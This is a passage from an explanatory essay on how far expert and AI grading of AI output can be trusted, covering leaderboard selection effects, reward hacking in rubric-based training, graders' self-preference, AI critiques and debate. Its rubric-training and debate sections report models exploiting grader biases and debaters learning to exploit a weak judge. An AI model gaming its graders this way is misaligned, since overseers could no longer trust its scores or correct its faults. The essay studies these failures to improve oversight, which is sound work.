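However, this is one case, and it is well known because the release went wrong. OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so we can't tell from this episode how much weight such a vague complaint deserves. OpenAI has since said it will let qualitative concerns block a release even when the user trial looks good.

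### Public leaderboards

A high ranking on Chatbot Arena attracts publicity, so companies have a reason to optimise for its users' votes. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. They identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

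Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. It estimated that private testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this advantage disappears as new users vote. It also objected to a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose the spread between versions themselves. That objection is fair, since the assumed spread determines the size of the gain. Their paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

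But new votes correct only part of the problem. Suppose a version's score is the sum of quality, appeal and luck, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 versions, its score will on average be about 3.06 points above that of an average version. New voters with the same tastes would put the lead at 2.04, because the luck is gone, but only 1.02 of that is quality. Arena's reply and the test with identical copies both deal with luck, but neither shows how much of a winning model's lead comes from appeal.

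Llama 4 is a better example of appeal. The Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place was an experimental chat version, not the model Meta released, as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. The released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), although the differences in score between models were often small. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "Results were fudged a little bit". The 30-place drop shows how much the choice of version can matter to voters, but the ranking can't show which version did better work. By September 2025, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, had a policy of listing only generally available models.

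Singh and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. They trained the same small model on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% coming from the site. The model's win rate against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

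Arena points out that an AI model, not people, graded the ArenaHard answers. The gain may also reflect real improvement, since practice on the questions people ask could make a model better at answering them, and MMLU wouldn't measure that. The experiment shows that a large gain on one measure need not carry over to another, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse in any important way.

### Training against a rubric

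Training against a rubric can go wrong if the AI grader misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves out something important.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions, using rewards from one AI grader that scored the answers against rubrics. A panel of three stronger AI models from different companies then scored the same answers against the same rubrics.

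With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. Among the criteria for medical questions that GPT-4o-mini had only just begun to mark as met, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. A grader might pass a memo on "states the notice period and cites the amendment" when it only states a notice period.

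Medical training with the stronger grader did not solve the other problem. When the panel compared answers from before and after this training using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list what a memo on the lease must contain far more easily than every false or useless thing it might contain.

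*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared two sets of criteria from HealthBench. One was a detailed checklist for each question, similar to the rubrics used in training. Physicians wrote the other set to check whether an answer got the main decision right, and it was not used in training. After training, a small model's score on the checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same AI grader applied both sets, so a difference between graders can't explain the gap. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

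Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same, so length wasn't the main cause. The paper attributes much of the problem to adding up points, which lets an answer that omits a decision make up the lost points on easier items. The invented bakery rubric has this weakness, since Memo A earned seven of ten points with the wrong notice period.

The researchers tested the reward for this weakness before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effect of deleting the key advice was barely distinguishable from that of rewording.

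Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if an answer meets all of them. Suppose the bakery's rubric gives three points for the right notice period and two for the right address. Suppose also that a system gets the notice period right 20% of the time and the address 50% of the time. The table shows the expected gain from raising either success rate by 50 percentage points, assuming the two are independent.

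| Improvement | Points added separately | Five points only if both are right |
|---|---|---|
| Address, from 50% to 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Notice period, from 20% to 70% | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Fixing the notice period earns one and a half times as much as fixing the address when the points are separate, and two and a half times as much when they are grouped. Grouping therefore gives the system more reason to work on the harder item.

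Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit if the answer makes a serious mistake such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, well above 26.0 but far below the untrained model's 54.1. Adding up points was therefore only part of the problem. The untrained model is not an ideal standard, though, because its cautious answers met few of the detailed requirements.

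Longer training can turn an early improvement into a decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored a model's medical answers every 20 steps with a stronger AI grader than the one used in training. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score dropped by more than 21 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out about half of the grading criteria at each step, so the model couldn't always rely on the same ones, reduced this drop to about 16 points.

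The most dangerous kinds of appeal may be those found about as often in good work as in bad. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave an AI grader a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for answers that praised themselves, and recorded when a model in training began to exploit it. This happened in six of eight runs. The three earliest cases, between steps 68 and 116, involved features about as common in good answers as in bad ones. In the two latest, around steps 460 and 478, the feature was clearly more common in bad answers.

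The proposed explanation is that training reinforces whatever good answers contain, including features that don't make them good. A habit such as citing clause numbers could spread at first because it appears in careful memos, and later because graders like it. Six runs with one small model are only weak evidence for this.

AI graders supplied the scores in all of these rubric experiments, even when physicians had written the criteria. The graders may share the same faults, or mark down long answers more than a physician would. The models were also much smaller than current commercial ones. The experiments are good evidence that a rubric score can rise while the score from a stronger check stalls or falls, but they don't show how physicians would have judged the answers.

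### When quality rises with the score

Goel and colleagues used human experts, and their result was mostly favourable. They trained a model to write research plans, and a copy of the original model graded the plans against rubrics that another AI model had extracted from published papers. After about 120 steps, the training grader's score kept rising, but a stronger AI grader's score began to diverge from it, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

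Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared that version's plans with the original model's, with three experts for each of 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and when all three agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. The experts had taken no part in the training, so the model couldn't have learned their individual preferences.

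The experts also found weaknesses in the trained model's plans, which won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on how clear they were to carry out. The training grader had missed the feasibility problem, and its scores for cost and effort rose while the stronger grader's fell. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't show whether the experts' overall preference was right. It also can't show whether they would have noticed a decline, because they didn't see a version of the model from after the graders' scores diverged.

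Other results suggest that rubric training can improve the work itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports gains on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with an answer key, where presentation doesn't help. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two AI graders that never saw the rubric ranked every rubric-trained version above the version trained without one. Even in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, graders without a rubric preferred the trained models for dialogue and writing. The sharp fall was in medicine, where one missed decision can matter more than everything else in an answer.

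Training a model for professional work therefore doesn't in itself imply a loss of quality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes "targeted training for professional environments" and says that the model can produce polished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The announcement doesn't say what rewards the training used or whether they included experts' verdicts. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra had a length-adjusted score of 63.4% on the professional version of HealthBench, compared with 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the rate of hallucination (making things up) on an internal test fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Those results suggest that substance improved as well as presentation.

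The best argument for continuing to trust experts is that many panels' verdicts are never used in training. A model can't adapt to the quirks of lawyers whose verdicts it never receives, and a panel that grades a finished system can't influence that system. If the panel's score rises along with the training score, real improvement is a likely explanation, and the two scores together are much better evidence of it than the training score alone.

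Approval from a separate panel of lawyers doesn't prove quality, because they may share the tastes of the lawyers whose verdicts shaped the training. A panel can also lose its independence even if no one uses its verdicts as a training reward. If a developer shows the panel 16 versions and releases the one it scores highest, that score is likely to be too high, as with any score used to pick a winner, because the selection favors versions the panel happened to overrate.

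## What makes expert grading more trustworthy?

Keeping a panel's verdicts out of training prevents models from being optimised against them, but the graders can still be noisy, share a bias or miss an error. Most remedies address only one or two of these problems. Averaging several graders' scores reduces noise but doesn't remove a shared bias. Supplying missing context probably reduces noise too, since HealthBench's physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when a conversation lacked information. Neither remedy helps much when graders miss an error because they haven't read the relevant material, such as a lawyer who doesn't open an amendment to a lease.

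### Time, files and tools

More time helps graders catch errors, at least when finding them takes patience rather than knowledge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories. Most readers who had 45 seconds with the text had answered these questions wrong, while every reader without a time limit had answered them correctly. Because the researchers chose the questions for this pattern, the results show that more time can correct a wrong verdict, but not how often it does.

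In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to review code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than an AI system did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. An extra hour might lead to longer reviews, but graders who don't know a library need help from a colleague who does.

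Graders also need the source material. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people who answered two-choice questions about stories they couldn't read were right 60% of the time. In earlier work, people who could read the story scored 89% on questions of this kind. A lawyer who grades a memo about a lease without seeing the lease is closer to the people who couldn't read the story.

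None of these studies randomly varied how much time or how many files professionals had when grading the same AI deliverables, so we don't know how much changing either would lower a lawyer's false approval rate.

### Separating content from presentation

If graders share a tendency to favor polished work, scoring correctness separately might limit the effect, but a test with AI graders suggests that this works only in part. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write research ideas as short cards and then expand each card into a detailed plan without changing the core idea. Two AI graders scored both forms. In one version of the system, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 out of 5 for the cards to 4.08 for the plans. Scores for contribution changed by at most 0.14 points, and those for importance fell slightly.

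The extra detail didn't raise every score, and separate scores are useful because they can show this. But presentation can influence even a scale that seems to measure substance. Liu and colleagues conclude that soundness scores mainly tracked how detailed the description was. The longer plans also drew on further literature searches, however, so some of the arguments may really have improved.

A common format removes differences in presentation before the grader sees the work. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing concepts to combine into a research idea. The same language model wrote up every idea from the same prompt, so no method could win through better prose. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees in computing gave ideas from the researchers' own method and ideas from Claude the same average score, 4.03, and gave random combinations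 of concepts an average of 3.75. With only ten ideas per method, that small gap may be due to chance. It may also mean that fluent write-ups made the random combinations look sensible, since the common format gave every idea the same polish.

For slide decks and designs, layout is part of the job, and Patwardhan and colleagues deliberately did not change the style of GDPval's deliverables. As a compromise, one expert could check the facts in a plain version while another judges the original as a client would see it. The plain version would need checking too, because reformatting can introduce or remove errors.

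### Planted errors

Planted errors let researchers measure a false approval rate, and McAleese and colleagues describe a careful way to create them. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an AI reviewer missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, to exclude the most obvious bugs. People who later compared reviews of the code agreed with one another more when they could see the written explanation of the bug.

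For the bakery, researchers could take correct memos and change six months to three. Suppose a lawyer grades 20 memos with one planted error each and accepts six. The estimated false approval rate is 30%, but a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of errors and z is 1.96. With p at 0.30 and n at 20, the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. A second lawyer who accepted ten of the 20 would have an interval of 30% to 70%, so the two could easily be equally careful. With 100 planted errors, of which the first lawyer accepted 30, the interval would narrow to between 22% and 40%.

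The test must also include correct memos. Otherwise a lawyer who rejected every memo would get a perfect score, and one who knew that every memo contained an error would keep looking until they found it.

Researchers can then use the rates to correct a panel's overall verdict. If a is the share of memos that the panel accepts, t the share of correct memos it accepts, and f its false approval rate, then

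share of memos that are correct = (a − f) / (t − f).

Suppose lawyers accept 84% of an AI system's memos and are known to accept 95% of correct ones. If f, the share of incorrect memos they accept, is 30%, then about 83% of the memos are correct. That estimate rises to 86% if f is 15%, the low end of the interval, and falls to 74% if f is 52%, the high end. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to show that the acceptance rate may be misleading, but too few to give a precise figure in its place.

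The correction also depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder to catch than a set of natural bugs, and more severe on average. But a reviewer had already caught each of the natural bugs, so the set left out the ones that people miss. If training has made a system's real errors harder to notice, graders tested on simple planted errors, such as a changed number, will look better than they are. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing graders on real AI errors that were found only in a much slower review.

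Planted errors measure how careless graders are but don't make them more careful. An employer could use the results to choose graders or to decide which documents need a second reader. Training is less certain to help, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers hardly improved after it.

### Can an AI grader stand in for experts?

AI graders are cheap and don't get tired, so they can reduce noise, but they may share experts' biases and have their own. GDPval's automated grader, which compares two deliverables as an expert would, agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Correcting for chance, with the same assumed shares of wins, ties and losses as before, widens the gap: agreement is about 0.30 for the AI grader and 0.40 between experts, a difference of about a quarter.

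The automated grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when it judged work from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. They excluded some tasks partly because the grader had no internet access and could run only Python. They don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

Elaborate instructions may not be enough to make AI graders match experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing AI graders on essays, biology tasks and attempts to make models misbehave, using expert grades as the standard. A single plain rubric reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline AI graders. Splitting the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria did consistently worse than simpler approaches.

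Two other studies from 2026 report that an AI grader agreed with experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. Liu and colleagues had three experts score 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. A smaller model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43.

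Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI to compare ten pairs of research reports written by an AI system, with five people judging each pair. Their AI grader agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the difference could be due to chance. The AI grader also matched the majority's choice on eight of the ten pairs. Random guessing would match at least eight about 5% of the time.

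Even if larger studies confirm these results, they won't show that the AI grader judges quality as well as the participants do. One reason is that a consistent grader can agree with noisy graders more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each participant chooses the generally favoured report 70% of the time. Two participants will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a grader who always chose the favoured report would agree with each participant 70% of the time. Consistency alone could therefore explain the 68%, whether or not the favoured reports were better.

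If two experts' scores correlate at 0.57, a grader that exactly reproduced what those scores have in common would correlate with each expert at √0.57, or 0.75. But what they have in common may include a bias. If 60% of the variance in their shared opinion came from a taste for detail and 40% from real quality, and the two were unrelated, a grader that measured only detail would correlate with each expert at √(0.57 × 0.6), or 0.58. It would match each expert about as well as they match each other, while ignoring quality.

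That split is invented, but a preference for detail is a realistic possibility, since the soundness scores rose when the same ideas were written at greater length. Giving AI graders and experts work with the same planted errors would be a better test than measuring how often they agree, because it would show whether either accepts wrong work and whether they miss the same errors.

### Graders that favour their own answers

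Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in medicine. They took eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and had each one answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. All eight models then ranked the eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written which. For each answer,

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from its own model.

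Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other models rank it on average. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most, by 2.94 places, and the smaller Qwen model least, by 0.32. The measure slightly overstates the effect because each of the other graders also moves its own answer up, which pushes the rest down. If all eight were equally biased, each would have moved its own answer up by about 1.07 places.

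A model may rank its own answer first simply because that answer is the best, so it is important to compare its ranking with other graders' rankings of the same answer. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals, but the other models also ranked them highest overall. The smaller Qwen model placed its own answers above only 18.8% of their rivals, yet it still ranked them higher than the other graders did.

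Hiding model names from AI graders did little to reduce their preference for their own answers, which was 1.24 places on 200 questions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the rubric didn't help either. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer. A grader from another company avoids the most direct form of this bias, and a panel of graders from several companies dilutes it.

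Neither remedy would remove a preference that all the models share. The graders ranked an answer 1.31 places higher on average when it was twice as long, after the researchers accounted for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. Longer answers may also have been more useful. A physician review was still incomplete, so the study can't show whether doctors would have agreed with the rankings.

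### AI critiques for human graders

An AI system can help experts grade by pointing out possible errors for them to check, mainly so that they miss fewer. An early example was OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues introduced. It read a question and an answer, quoted passages from the answer and commented on what was wrong with them. Programmers rated several critiques of the same code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Most of the code contained planted bugs, so the raters could tell whether a critique had found a known bug.

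Reviewers who started from comments by CriticGPT, an AI critic, wrote much more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. CriticGPT's own reviews were about as complete but contained more invented bugs and trivial objections. Reviewers improved on them mainly by deleting comments and less often by adding their own. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one.

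McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, reviewers who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably found real errors, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false objection.

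A later paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), shows how an AI assistant can mislead raters. Its raters checked whether sentences were factually correct, with various kinds of AI help. On sentences the assistant got wrong, raters did worse with its verdict than with no help, even though it also showed them its evidence and reasoning.

An AI assistant's good record can add to the risk that an expert trusts it too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI advisers became more persuasive after giving helpful advice, while human advisers did not. Human advisers also gained a clearer advantage from arguing for the truth than AI advisers did. A lawyer whose assistant has been right about 50 leases may therefore be less inclined to read the next one. The participants were not professionals judging work in their own field, so the size of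 the effect on a lawyer is unknown.

Critiques can also make graders agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people received the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could reflect a shared error rather than less noise, since all four people could have missed a fatal flaw that the critique overlooked. One of them, who also consulted the paper, warned that the critique might be biased. The AI system that wrote the critique found no fault with it and rated it 8.

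The trial involved only one paper, but the precaution Wahid and colleagues suggest for group discussions would help here too. If graders write down a verdict before they see the critique, and then note the reason for any change, it will be clear whether the assistant is correcting errors or introducing them.

### Debate

A single assistant may argue well for a wrong answer. In debate, a second AI system argues the other side, so a human judge hears objections that the first would leave out. This is supposed to help judges miss fewer errors and make the errors they do miss harder to exploit in training. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

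Michael and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge pick the right answer, using human debaters mostly from a university debating team. Two debaters who had read a story defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short, verified quotations from it. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. In the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who was assigned to argue for the right answer half the time. Judges were correct 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to one adviser.

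In 46% of the errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the errors with a single adviser, the adviser had withheld the relevant evidence from the judge. Errors from missed arguments or evidence should become rarer as debaters improve, but errors from withheld evidence could become more common as advisers improve. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate had no advantage.

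A few months later, Khan and colleagues found an advantage for debate with AI debaters. They also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted would work best. As persuasiveness increased, an AI judge became less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate after debates, where an equally persuasive opponent could answer false arguments.

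More recent studies used no hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), instances of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar topics in science and technology. The table shows how often human judges were right.

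| Subject and debaters | Before or without help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debaters | 63% | less accurate than debate | 70% |
| Science and technology, AI debaters | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

The gains are smaller in the last two rows, and after debate, judges in the last row were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Many of them had started with a false belief, which made the task harder. The earlier set-up also favoured debate, because the debaters had a text that the judge didn't. Carro and colleagues note that when debaters had no such extra information, other researchers found no consistent advantage over letting an AI judge answer directly. In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's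 accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

None of the human judges in these studies graded work in their own profession. Debate might still help a lawyer, since an AI system arguing against Memo A would have a strong incentive to quote the amendment. But it would help less if the lawyer would have opened the amendment anyway. Grading most deliverables also doesn't involve choosing between two answers, one of them correct. A debate about whether a floor plan is good enough may end with two reasonable arguments and no fact to settle it.

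Debate can also be part of training. In training where an AI grader supplies the reward, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) added a turn in which a model criticised the answer, and this reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. The result is direct evidence that criticism can counter optimisation against AI graders, but it did not test expert graders. In another experiment that Carro and colleagues cite, training with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

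### Checking results instead of opinions

The surest way to avoid a grader's errors is to assess the work without a grader. For open-ended work, this usually replaces only part of the grader's judgment.

Small facts are the easiest to check automatically. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program checked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the story, and judges were told to trust only those that did. A similar tool could check every quotation in a legal memo. But Memo A could pass by accurately quoting the three months in the main lease, even though an amendment had replaced that figure, because the tool would check only the wording. Software tests and formal proofs are stricter, but they also depend on someone specifying the right requirement.

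Carrying out a research idea gives graders more evidence about it. Artiles and colleagues had an automated system carry out 40 research ideas, ten from each method, and write reports on the results. An AI grader then compared the reports, so the better evidence still had to be judged. The experiments also changed what was being tested. Only two of the ten ideas from Claude had centred on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, but eight of the ten final reports did. If the system drifted away from an idea, a disappointing report doesn't show that the idea was bad.

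Later outcomes don't depend on a grader's first impression, but they can be hard to interpret. Artiles and colleagues trained a version of their method on papers published before 2025 and had it rank more than a million combinations of three concepts. When they ranked only by how well the concepts fitted together, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in papers from 2025, compared with 21 expected by chance. However, all but 29 of the 762 had already appeared in earlier papers in the collection. Publication also shows only that researchers pursued an idea, not that it was good.

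Liu and colleagues gave AI systems only older literature and checked whether they proposed something close to a later paper. Someone still had to judge what counted as close. For the best-scoring version of their system, one AI grader found the later paper's key mechanism among the proposals in 21% of cases, and another found it in 11%. The models may also have seen some of the later papers in training.

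In everyday professional work, outcomes are also usually available only for work that someone accepted. Suppose a law firm accepts 84 of 100 memos and later learns that eight of these were wrong. It can't calculate its lawyers' false approval rate, the share of wrong memos that they accepted, because it doesn't know how many of the 16 rejected memos were wrong. If 12 were, the rate is 40%, and if two were, it is 80%. To estimate the rate, the firm would have to give the rejected memos, or a random sample of them, a slow second review.
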